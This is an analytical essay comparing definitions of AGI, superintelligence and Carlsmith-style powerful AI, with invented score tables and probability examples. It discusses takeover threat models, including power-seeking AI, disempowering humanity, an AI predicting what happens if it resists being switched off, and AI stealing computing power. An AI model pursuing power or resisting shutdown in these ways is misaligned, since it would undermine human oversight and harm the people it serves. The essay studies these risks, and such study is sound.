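In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards of general intelligence, based on a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities, but think performance should settle the matter. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that this evidence is only as reliable as the tests. A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions, or badly because the data didn't cover the subject, and the score alone doesn't show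 why. Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't correct for this.

OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026. To meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. That complaint is strange under the definition he and Legg popularised, which requires only what people can typically do. A machine that matches a leading AI researcher far exceeds that standard, at least on the tasks he gives it. He must either now require more of AGI than the definition does or think that typical people have the spark too.

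Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would learn better than we do from far less reading. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. An exam could test for this kind of intelligence only if it also took account of how much material the system had learned from.

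Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, set out his own standard in 2022. It requires AI to be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A system that could attempt all five but failed a quarter of the time would satisfy Agüera y Arcas and Norvig but not Marcus. A system without a body would fail the cooking task, although most definitions exclude physical tasks.

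A disagreement is factual if the two sides expect different results from some experiment, and verbal if they don't. Whether a model can solve problems unlike any in its training data and how often it makes mistakes are both questions of fact. Whether Astra has a creative spark might become a factual question if Goertzel said what a system with the spark would do that Astra can't. But Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on how much text a model was trained on and how well it reasons, and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only Bach makes efficient learning part of the definition.

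*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based on performance. It failed under Chollet's approach, the levels of Morris and colleagues and the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may no longer hold. But the evidence about the systems was the same each time, so it can't explain why the verdicts differed.

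### Should we drop the term?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until we specify four things: the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources the system may use. He writes the full claim as

AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, 𝒯 the set of tasks, μ their frequencies, Π the scoring rule and B the budget. To find the system's average performance, we multiply its score on each task by how often that task comes up, and add the results.

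Suppose a system scores 0.95 on office tasks and 0.40 on household tasks, and AGI requires an average of at least 0.80. If 90% of the tasks are office tasks, the system averages 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 and passes. If only half are office tasks, the same system averages 0.675 and fails. We therefore can't say whether it is AGI without specifying the mix of tasks.

Majumdar thinks that the usual one-sentence definitions of AGI fail. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, or on what tasks. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because there are problems that no computer program can solve. If we limit it to some class of problems, what counts as AGI depends on which class we choose.

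He also shows mathematically that a system can stop counting as AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, if its performance collapses on some nearby tasks. A second result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. An AI that kept redesigning itself therefore could not rely on a perfect internal test of whether each new version was still AGI.

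The best reply is to accept that general intelligence is relative to a choice of tasks, weights and resources, and then to specify them. Hendrycks and colleagues have already chosen their tasks and weights, though they are less exact about resources. Many useful terms are relative in the same way. Whether someone is a competent driver depends on the roads, the weather and the examiner's standards, but we still hold driving tests. The sensitivity to small changes is a good reason to test systems on reworded questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The result about computer programs is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a similar limit applies to almost any claim about what software does. Programmers can often prove that a particular program sorts lists correctly, even though no program can decide this for every possible piece of software.

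Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would replace the term "AGI". They argue that no system with limited resources could be general in the sense of being able to do literally anything, since effort spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They also think it is misleading to call a system general because it can do what humans do, since humans are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, but we think he is good at chess only because other humans are worse, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

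Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every computable environment. They believe a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

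They are right about real people, but "general" can still be the right word. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner refers many patients to specialists. We call them general because they cover far more than a shoe shop or a heart surgeon does. Humans are general in this ordinary sense, unlike chess engines.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps in what we can do. They say progress towards it would be easier to measure, because testers could time how long a system takes to learn new tasks. But the testers would still have to choose the tasks, and "important" is no more precise than "general". If an AI learned to design drugs in a day but took a year to learn to teach children, whether it counted as adaptable would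 depend on which task the testers chose.

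## What counts as powerful AI in Carlsmith's sense

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith counts an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" and great skill at those tasks would "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. A system can meet this threshold without being general.

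### The best humans at some set of tasks

An AI that found slightly more security flaws than the world's best hacker would outperform the best humans at hacking. Carlsmith does not say whether the hacker may use her own software, which could change the result. He also leaves cost out of the comparison, so an AI could qualify even if it cost far more than the person it beat. He considers cost separately, when he asks whether building such systems will be financially feasible.

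"Some set of tasks" could be a single task. Carlsmith offers his list only as examples, and the summary at the start of his report leaves out hacking, which his full definition includes. Whether a system qualifies can depend on how we describe the task. AlphaFold doesn't qualify if the task is scientific research, because people still choose which proteins to study and what to do with the results. If the task is predicting protein structures, AlphaFold outperforms the best humans, but it qualifies only if that skill alone brings significant power.

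Carlsmith counts smaller systems together if they jointly automate a task. For example, one might read scientific papers, another might design experiments, and a third might control the laboratory's robots. Together they might outperform the best scientists even if none of them could do research alone, so someone who tested each system separately would not see that the group had crossed the threshold. If the group still needed a human to choose the experiments, it would not qualify, because it would not have fully automated research.

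### Significant power in today's world

Carlsmith doesn't say how much power counts as significant. Some trading programs buy and sell shares in under a thousandth of a second, faster than any human can, and make their owners a great deal of money. Money is a form of power, so these programs already have advanced capabilities on a generous reading. But the threshold is meant to identify AIs whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and fast share trading alone probably wouldn't put an AI in that group.

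The skills that bring power change over time, so whether an AI has advanced capabilities can depend on whether "today's world" means the world of 2021, when Carlsmith wrote, or the world in which the AI is running. Suppose an AI writes more persuasive messages than any human, and at first it can swing elections. A few years later, most people use software that summarises messages from strangers and strips out the rhetoric. The AI is still the best persuader in the world, but persuasion no longer brings much power. The AI still has advanced capabilities if "today" means 2021, but not if "today" moves with the calendar, even though its skills haven't declined. A fixed date suits forecasting, which needs a stable target, while a moving date suits judging whether a particular AI is dangerous now.

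Carlsmith says readers can substitute a more precise standard, and he prefers machines that do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. This standard is easier to define but much harder to meet, since an AI that was brilliant at science but couldn't lay bricks would fail it.

### Why Carlsmith set the threshold low

Carlsmith erred towards a necessary threshold rather than a sufficient one, and some simple probability shows why that is safer for estimating the total risk. Let D be disempowerment by AI, and T be the event that AI crosses some threshold first. Then:

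P(D) = P(T) × P(D | T) + P(not T) × P(D | not T)

The first product is the risk from AI above the threshold, and the second is the risk from AI below it. If disempowerment requires AI above the threshold, the second product is zero, and we can ignore AI below it.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI crosses a low threshold and, if it does, a 10% chance of disempowerment. The risk is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Now suppose there is only a 40% chance that AI crosses a higher threshold, with a 15% chance of disempowerment if it does. Someone who considered only the higher threshold would put the risk at 0.4 × 0.15, or 6%. They would miss the other 2%, which comes from AI that crosses the low threshold but not the high one. (These figures are invented.)

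A low threshold for what counts as powerful AI makes it easier to argue that someone will build such systems, but harder to argue that they could disempower anyone. Carlsmith asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities to the steps of his argument.

The low threshold also weakens an intuition behind that argument. People who worry about AI often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that the comparison may require AI to automate more of human thought than his threshold does. An AI with advanced capabilities might outdo humans only at hacking, whereas humans outdo chimpanzees at almost every kind of reasoning.

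Carlsmith also avoided the usual terms because people use them inconsistently. He says "AGI" sometimes just means "you know, the big AI thing", and he complains that the contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

### Carlsmith's tasks and Bostrom's superpowers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and said an AI that greatly excelled at one of them would have the corresponding "cognitive superpower". His list overlaps with Carlsmith's.

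| Carlsmith's task | Closest superpower on Bostrom's list | What the superpower could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Technology research | New weapons and means of surveillance |
| Engineering | Technology research | New weapons and means of surveillance |
| Business, military and political strategy | Strategizing | Success at distant goals despite intelligent opponents |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Social manipulation | Human helpers and influence over governments |
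| Hacking | Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
| No separate entry | Intelligence amplification | A more intelligent AI |
| No separate entry | Economic productivity | Wealth that can buy influence and equipment |

Carlsmith's list covers more of science and engineering than Bostrom's. Bostrom's technology research category covers designing and modelling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology. Carlsmith's scientific research category could also include discoveries that lead to no new technology, and his engineering category could include keeping a country's power stations running.

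One of the two abilities that Bostrom lists and Carlsmith doesn't is intelligence amplification, which is skill at making minds more intelligent, including through AI programming. Carlsmith could count this as scientific research, so an AI that excelled at it might still meet his threshold. But Bostrom had a reason to list it separately, because an AI that improved its own intelligence could use it to gain the other superpowers. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some writers do on AI that repeatedly improves itself and on a single actor that comes to dominate the world.

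Unlike Carlsmith, Bostrom also lists economic productivity, the ability to do intellectual work that people will pay for. If Carlsmith included it, an AI that was only the world's best accountant might count as powerful. One accountant's salary buys little power, but a million copies of the AI could earn a fortune. Carlsmith considers what systems could do in aggregate, so his threshold may cover more ordinary work than his examples suggest.

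The two lists also require different levels of performance. An AI slightly better than the best human hacker would have advanced capabilities but not the hacking superpower, which requires a large advantage. Bostrom wrote his list to explain what a superintelligence could do, and a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers.

### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. An AI could have advanced capabilities without the other two, for example if it were a tool that does nothing until someone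 asks it a question.

Carlsmith's standard example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill reliably produce certain results, but they aren't planners because they don't compare possible futures and choose the one they prefer.

The Go program AlphaGo is a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. But that model covers only the game, so AlphaGo has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of self-driving cars, at least as he understood them in 2021. They plan routes with something like an online map and predict what nearby drivers will do in the next few seconds, but they couldn't work out what would happen if they had more computing power. A strategically aware system could answer such questions about as well as a human, including what would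 happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith defines strategic awareness as a property of planners, so no system could have it without agentic planning. The closest case would be a language model that understood politics perfectly but used that understanding only to predict the next word, not to pursue any objective. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a model that writes an excellent business plan on request. The model hasn't engaged in agentic planning unless it chose those words to promote its own objectives.

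Carlsmith accepts that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, uses complicated strategies over long periods, but he couldn't tell whether it considers their long-term consequences or has simply learned what tends to work. He also allows a planner to consist of many parts that don't plan individually, so a company could end up with an APS system by connecting ten harmless programs it had bought.

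The properties may not be fully independent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system that outperforms the best humans at military, business and political strategy could accurately model power in the real world, and would therefore be strategically aware. That is plausible for strategy, since a good general has to understand what an army is for. It is much less plausible for engineering, because an AI could design excellent engines without knowing anything about governments. Even an AI strategist might only answer users' questions, so it would have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires but wouldn't use it to make its own plans.

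A human could also supply the properties an AI lacks. Critics of Carlsmith's approach point out that a dictator could use an AI with advanced capabilities but no objectives to seize power, perhaps before anyone builds an APS system. That might well be a catastrophe, but Carlsmith sets such cases aside because a human would still control the AI.

The extra properties also matter for forecasts, because a low capability threshold doesn't guarantee that APS systems will arrive early. Carlsmith thought there was about a 65% chance that building them would be possible and affordable before 2070. The evidence he listed concerned other thresholds, such as the first publicly known AGI, for which the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was 2038. If APS systems needed only advanced capabilities, they should arrive no later than an AGI that could outperform the best scientists. But an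 AGI might lack strategic awareness, and developers might prefer AI that doesn't plan. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and that the same may be true of most tasks that bring power.

### Carlsmith's later versions

Carlsmith (2023) announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he had cut his report to less than half its length. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the short version in their edited collection *Essays on Longtermism*. It appears to use the same threshold as the original. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the argument's premises from the 2025 essay, and they still concern "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", a phrase Carlsmith also used in the abstract of his 2021 report.

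His other recent essays concentrate on more capable AI. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes superintelligence as vastly better than human cognitive performance "across the board". An essay he published in February 2025, on when AI would seek power, is also mainly about superintelligent agents. But he wrote that it isn't clear how much advantage superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that were only somewhat better than humans, so his focus on superintelligence doesn't mean he thought only superintelligence was dangerous.

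Carlsmith changed the conditions on planning and awareness more than the condition on capability. The 2025 essay requires a system to stick to its plans long enough to carry them out. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares a system that fails this test to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. The system must also know enough to recognise that seizing power is an option, and must consider doing it.

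The 2025 essay adds that an AI will seek power only if it cares about results far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it. In 2021, Carlsmith said that an agentic planner need not have long-term objectives. An AI that cares only about finishing a piece of code in the next ten minutes might benefit from stealing computing power but have no time to do it. It could be an APS system by the 2021 definition and still have no reason to seek power.

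Carlsmith also says that seeking power must be the AI's best option overall, given its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way and how good the alternatives are. He admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about this. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the argument as a whole. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI could likewise understand what power would bring and still not want it because of what it would have to do to get it. Agentic planning and strategic awareness make power-seeking possible, but neither makes it likely without further assumptions about what the AI wants.

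In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, but by 2025 he thought that existing AI agents already met many of his conditions on agency and motivation.

### Amodei's powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for something broader, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his essays *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the term means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer as an office worker would, work by itself for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each thinking perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

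Amodei avoids the term "AGI", but his powerful AI is close to AGI at the level of the best experts. An AI that outperformed everyone at hacking and persuasion but was bad at biology and mathematics could meet Carlsmith's capability threshold, though not Amodei's. Amodei's description also includes the number of copies and their speed. Carlsmith's doesn't, so a single slow system could have advanced capabilities in his sense.

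### Thresholds defined by their effects

Carlsmith and Amodei both describe what an AI can do. Two other well-known terms describe what happens to the world as a result.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition lets people discuss how soon AI might change the world without agreeing on which abilities would do it. The change could be good or bad. AI that cured most diseases and did most of the world's work might be transformative while humans stayed in charge. AI that disempowered everyone would also be transformative, even without unusual economic growth.

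Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced "prepotent AI" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). AI is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. The definition doesn't require any particular skill, so machines that endlessly copied themselves might be prepotent even if they couldn't hold a conversation and knew nothing about governments.

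Neither term can do the work of Carlsmith's threshold. Suppose someone argues as follows:

1. People will build and deploy prepotent AI.
2. Humans cannot stop the changes that prepotent AI causes.
3. Therefore, AI will cause changes that humans cannot stop.

The argument is valid, but the second premise is true by definition, so only the first is in doubt. To support it, we would have to explain why AI with certain abilities would be impossible to stop, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. An engineer who wants to know whether a lorry will break a bridge has to weigh the lorry. Classifying it as a bridge-breaking lorry wouldn't help, because she would already need to know the answer to do that.

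Carlsmith rejects transformative AI as his starting point because he is trying to predict the transformation, which he calls "the result, not the cause".

Carlsmith's first premise, as he stated it in 2021, requires only that by 2070 people could build APS systems, some of which might pose little threat. Thorstad says that critics might challenge this premise by doubting that anyone could build "systems powerful enough to disempower humanity" by then, but that wording replaces a capability threshold with one defined by effects. A critic who accepts that people will build APS systems but denies that those systems could disempower anyone is objecting to a later premise.

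Carlsmith's own definition mentions power but doesn't have the same problem, because it isn't limited to tasks that would let an AI take power from humanity. We can find out which tasks bring power by looking at people. Generals, hackers and successful company founders have gained power through their skills, and none of them has disempowered humanity. Saying that an AI outperforms them therefore leaves open how much power it would gain and whether humans could take it back.

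## Which threshold implies which

Threshold A implies threshold B if no system could meet A without also meeting B. A single possible system that meets A but not B disproves the implication, even if nobody ever builds it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, Morris's of AGI and Carlsmith's of powerful AI are hard to compare in this way because each divides up human abilities differently. The comparison is much easier if we rewrite all three as conditions on the same list of domains.

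### The conditions

Let D be a list of N cognitive domains, and let P be the shorter list of the p domains in D that confer power, such as hacking and persuasion. A system has a score s in each domain. The reference scores in each domain are t for a typical human, b for the best human and f for a performance far beyond any human, so t < b < f. Let k be the number of exceptions that phrases such as "nearly all" and "virtually all" allow.

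| Threshold | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-human AGI | s ≥ t in at least N − k domains of D | At least as good as a typical human in nearly every domain |
| Worker-replacing AGI | s > b in at least N − k domains of D | Better than the best workers in nearly every domain |
| Superintelligence | s ≥ f in at least N − k domains of D | Far beyond the best humans in nearly every domain |
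| Powerful AI | s > b in at least one domain of P | Better than the best humans at something that confers power |

Carlsmith's preferred standard is machines that do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. The table's condition for worker-replacing AGI simplifies this standard by leaving out cost and physical work.

We still have to choose the reference scores. Most adults can't hack into anything, so if t is the score of a typical adult, a system that can't hack at all matches a typical human at hacking. Research has the same problem, since only a tiny minority of people can do cutting-edge work in quantum physics, as Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *Human ≠ AGI*. It is better to let t be the median score among adults who have the relevant skill, as Morris and colleagues do.

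The "far beyond" score is harder to set. One definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* puts superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse, but nobody knows how to measure that distance. For each family of tasks, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead divides the AI's average lead over a team of experts by the standard error of that lead. The AI passes if the result meets a set threshold, such as 2.

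This shows whether a lead is real, but not whether it is large. Suppose the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1, so the AI needs an average lead of 2 points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.1, so the AI needs a lead of only 0.2 points. Few people would say that an AI with such a small lead "greatly exceeds" human performance. We therefore require f to exceed b by a fixed margin. The size of that margin doesn't affect which thresholds imply which.

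### Six invented systems

The table below gives invented scores for six systems in ten domains, the first five of which confer power. In every domain, a typical human scores 50, the best human scores 100, and "far beyond" begins at 200. To meet any of the three broad thresholds, a system must reach the required score in at least nine of the ten domains.

| | Calculator | Hacking and persuasion specialist | Typical-human generalist | Generalist that outperforms all workers | Superintelligence | Superintelligence with a gap |
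|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | 10 | 50 | 110 | 300 | 300 |
| Engineering | 0 | 20 | 55 | 115 | 280 | 280 |
| Strategy | 0 | 35 | 50 | 105 | 250 | 250 |
| Hacking | 0 | 140 | 55 | 120 | 400 | 400 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 125 | 60 | 105 | 220 | 30 |
| Arithmetic | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Translation | 0 | 40 | 70 | 120 | 250 | 250 |
| Teaching | 0 | 30 | 50 | 105 | 210 | 210 |
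| Medical diagnosis | 0 | 10 | 60 | 130 | 300 | 300 |
| Composing music | 0 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 230 | 230 |
| **Typical-human AGI?** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Worker-replacing AGI?** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Superintelligence?** | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Powerful AI?** | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many composers write better music than the fourth system, so it "outperforms all workers" only in the loose sense that the threshold requires. The last two systems meet the same thresholds, although one is the best persuader in the world and the other is worse at persuasion than a typical human. We therefore can't tell how good an AI is at any particular skill just from knowing that it is superintelligent.

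### From superintelligence to AGI

In any domain, a score of at least f is also above b, and a score above b is also above t. Every domain that counts towards superintelligence therefore counts towards both kinds of AGI, so superintelligence implies worker-replacing AGI, which implies typical-human AGI. The reverse implications fail because the generalist that outperforms all workers isn't a superintelligence, and the typical-human generalist couldn't replace the best workers.

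*AI as IA* (2025) agrees that superintelligence in the strict sense entails a form of AGI, but notes that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform humans in one field and can't be used outside it. These are not AGI, so calling a system a "superintelligence" does not by itself imply that it is general.

Whether one threshold implies another also depends on how many exceptions each definition allows. The highest level of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* requires the full range of human cognitive tasks, while the level below it requires only a majority of domains. The superintelligence with a gap reaches only the lower of these levels because its persuasion score is 30. If AGI allows no exceptions and superintelligence allows one, a system can be superintelligent without being AGI.

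Physical work gives a stronger reason why superintelligence need not imply AGI. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come from a theory of human intelligence that also includes physical and sensory abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these. A superintelligence without a body could be far beyond humans in the ten abilities but have none of the other six. It would then cover 10 out of 16, or about 63%, which is not "nearly all". It would also fail the test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

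Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A superintelligence could fail to meet this standard just because it costs too much.

Yampolskiy argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, so each implies the other. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Humans don't qualify, since narrow AI can already do things that no unaided person could learn, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. An AGI in his sense could learn to do whatever a superintelligence does.

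That conclusion rests on confusing what a system can learn with what it can do now. A system that could learn anything, but had so far learned only arithmetic, would have the same scores as the calculator. It might become a superintelligence in a week or in a thousand years, but it wouldn't be one yet. Yampolskiy also accepts that an AGI restricted to the domains and abilities of human experts would be the same as human-level AI. Most people who say "AGI" mean something closer to that restricted version, which doesn't imply superintelligence.

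### Powerful AI and the other thresholds

The specialist is better than the best humans at hacking and persuasion but worse than a typical human in seven of the ten domains, so powerful AI implies neither AGI nor superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* gives two less artificial examples, either of which could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complicated attacks on targets such as power grids and financial systems. Either would count as powerful AI if it outperformed the best humans at its task.

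Typical-human AGI doesn't imply powerful AI either. The typical-human generalist beats the best humans only at arithmetic, which no longer gives anyone much power. But real systems may have more uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are. If those tasks include hacking, the first typical-human AGI will also be powerful AI, though the definition of AGI doesn't require it.

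Even an AGI that counts as "superhuman" may not be powerful AI. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper on game theory, calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any other, and never plays worse than average in the judgement of experts. An AI that was better than people at chess and matched them at everything else would qualify, but it would have no advantage in research, strategy or any other domain that confers power.

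Worker-replacing AGI implies powerful AI in the table. It must score higher than the best human in every domain, with at most one exception, so it does so in at least four of the five power-conferring domains. This assumes that "better than human workers" means better than the best ones, but an employer may need only an AI that is better than the person now doing the job. A system that scored 60 in every domain would do better than the typical worker and could put a great many people out of work, but it would not be powerful AI.

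Superintelligence implies powerful AI for the same reason, provided there are fewer exceptions than domains that confer power. If p domains confer power and a superintelligence has at most k exceptions, it must be far beyond humans in at least p − k of those domains. With p = 5 and k = 1, that is at least four. If k is at least p, the implication no longer holds, because every domain that confers power could be an exception.

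With a longer list of domains, an AI can be a superintelligence without being powerful AI. Suppose we divide human abilities into 100 domains, of which only five confer power, and count 95 out of 100 as "virtually all". An AI could then qualify as a superintelligence by being far beyond humans at the other 95, from botany to crossword puzzles, while being mediocre at research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. If we had divided the power-conferring domains as finely as the others, they might have made up 50 of the 100, and an AI with five exceptions would still be far beyond humans in at least 45 of them.

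If an AI had gaps in five of 100 domains, chosen at random, the chance that they would be exactly the five that confer power is 1 in 75,287,520. Gaps in real systems wouldn't be random, though. A developer might train an AI to be bad at hacking and persuasion because those skills are dangerous.

It might be difficult to remove power-conferring skills from a superintelligence without damaging its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that cognitive abilities depend heavily on each other, and that complex tasks rarely use just one. An AI that was far better than any human at programming would probably know how to find flaws in other people's programs. A superintelligence without power-conferring skills is possible in principle, but we shouldn't expect to get one without trying, and perhaps not even if we do try.

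### Why the thresholds don't form a ladder

People often picture AI progress as a ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* has a table that runs from narrow AI to full AGI and superintelligence, although it describes the categories as points on continuous spectra. The order holds for the upper categories. If the definitions cover the same cognitive domains and allow the same exceptions, every superintelligence is a worker-replacing AGI, and every worker-replacing AGI is a typical-human AGI.

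A superintelligence is also an AGI. Narrow AI isn't a lower threshold on the same scale, because "narrow" means that a system isn't general, so an AGI can't also be a narrow AI.

Powerful AI has no single place on the ladder, since a system can meet that threshold with or without being AGI. Four thresholds that a system either meets or doesn't give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Ten are impossible if superintelligence implies worker-replacing AGI, which implies both typical-human AGI and powerful AI. A system can meet:

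- none of the thresholds, like the calculator
- only powerful AI, like the specialist
- only typical-human AGI, like the typical-human generalist
- both typical-human AGI and powerful AI, like a typical-human generalist that is also the world's best hacker
- every threshold except superintelligence, like the generalist that outperforms all workers
- all four thresholds.

Powerful AI and typical-human AGI can't be ranked on a ladder, because neither definition implies the other. Putting AGI on the lower rung could suggest that there is no need to worry about powerful AI until AGI arrives, and putting powerful AI there could suggest that any AGI must be able to outperform the best hackers or strategists.

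If worker-replacing AGI implies powerful AI, then powerful AI must arrive no later, and a consistent forecast must make it at least as likely by any given date. Carlsmith cites a survey that asked experts about unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability they gave for such machines by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts the higher figure, and takes "better" to mean better than the best workers, should think powerful AI by 2066 is more likely than not. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because the experts' answers were inconsistent.

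Doubting AGI doesn't imply doubting powerful AI. Someone certain that no machine will match humans across the board this century could still expect one to outperform every human hacker next year.

### Counting copies together

All the scores in the table are for systems working alone. But Carlsmith, like Genewein and colleagues, uses definitions that allow many AI systems to count as one, so the thresholds a model meets can change even if the model doesn't.

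Suppose a copy of the typical-human generalist has a probability q of finding a certain security flaw in a week. If n copies search independently, the probability that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that one copy finds the flaw, is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 5,000 copies finds it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If the best human hacker has a one in ten chance, the copies together are far more likely to find it than she is. Typical-human AGI may therefore be powerful AI when we count the copies together, even though a single copy isn't.

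The formula makes three generous assumptions. The first is that each copy has some chance of finding the flaw. If the flaw is too subtle for any of them, q is zero and a billion copies would do no better than one. The second is that the copies search independently, but identical copies may all look in the same places and make the same mistakes. The third is that someone can recognise the right answer. That is easy for a security flaw, which can be tested by trying to exploit it, but hard for a military strategy when 5,000 copies have each proposed a different one.

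Genewein and colleagues think that human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members work in parallel and have different specialities. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they can gain the benefits of diversity, for example by starting from different instructions. Copies might be easier to organise than people, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of managers. But larger groups still need more coordination and computing power, so each additional copy may add less than the one before.

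Enough copies of a typical-human AGI might amount to a superintelligence in fields where the work splits into many small parts, but not on a problem that requires an idea none of the copies could have. By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, the copies would have to do roughly 100,000 years of expert work in a single year. If each copy did a fifth as much useful work as an expert in the same time, 500,000 copies could do that much.

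Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of human-level AGIs would probably be superhuman, at least in how much they get done. Running that many may also become affordable. Effective computing power takes account of better hardware, more investment and more efficient programs. If it grew tenfold every year for a decade, ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today. Genewein and colleagues don't claim that growth will continue for that long.

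Comparing a group of AIs with one person gives the group an unfair advantage. Five thousand ordinary human hackers would also find more flaws than the best hacker in the world, but we wouldn't usually call their abilities superhuman. If we compare 5,000 AI copies with 5,000 typical hackers working at the same speed, they would do about equally well. The copies count as powerful AI only if we compare them with the best individual, or if they far outnumber the human hackers opposing them.

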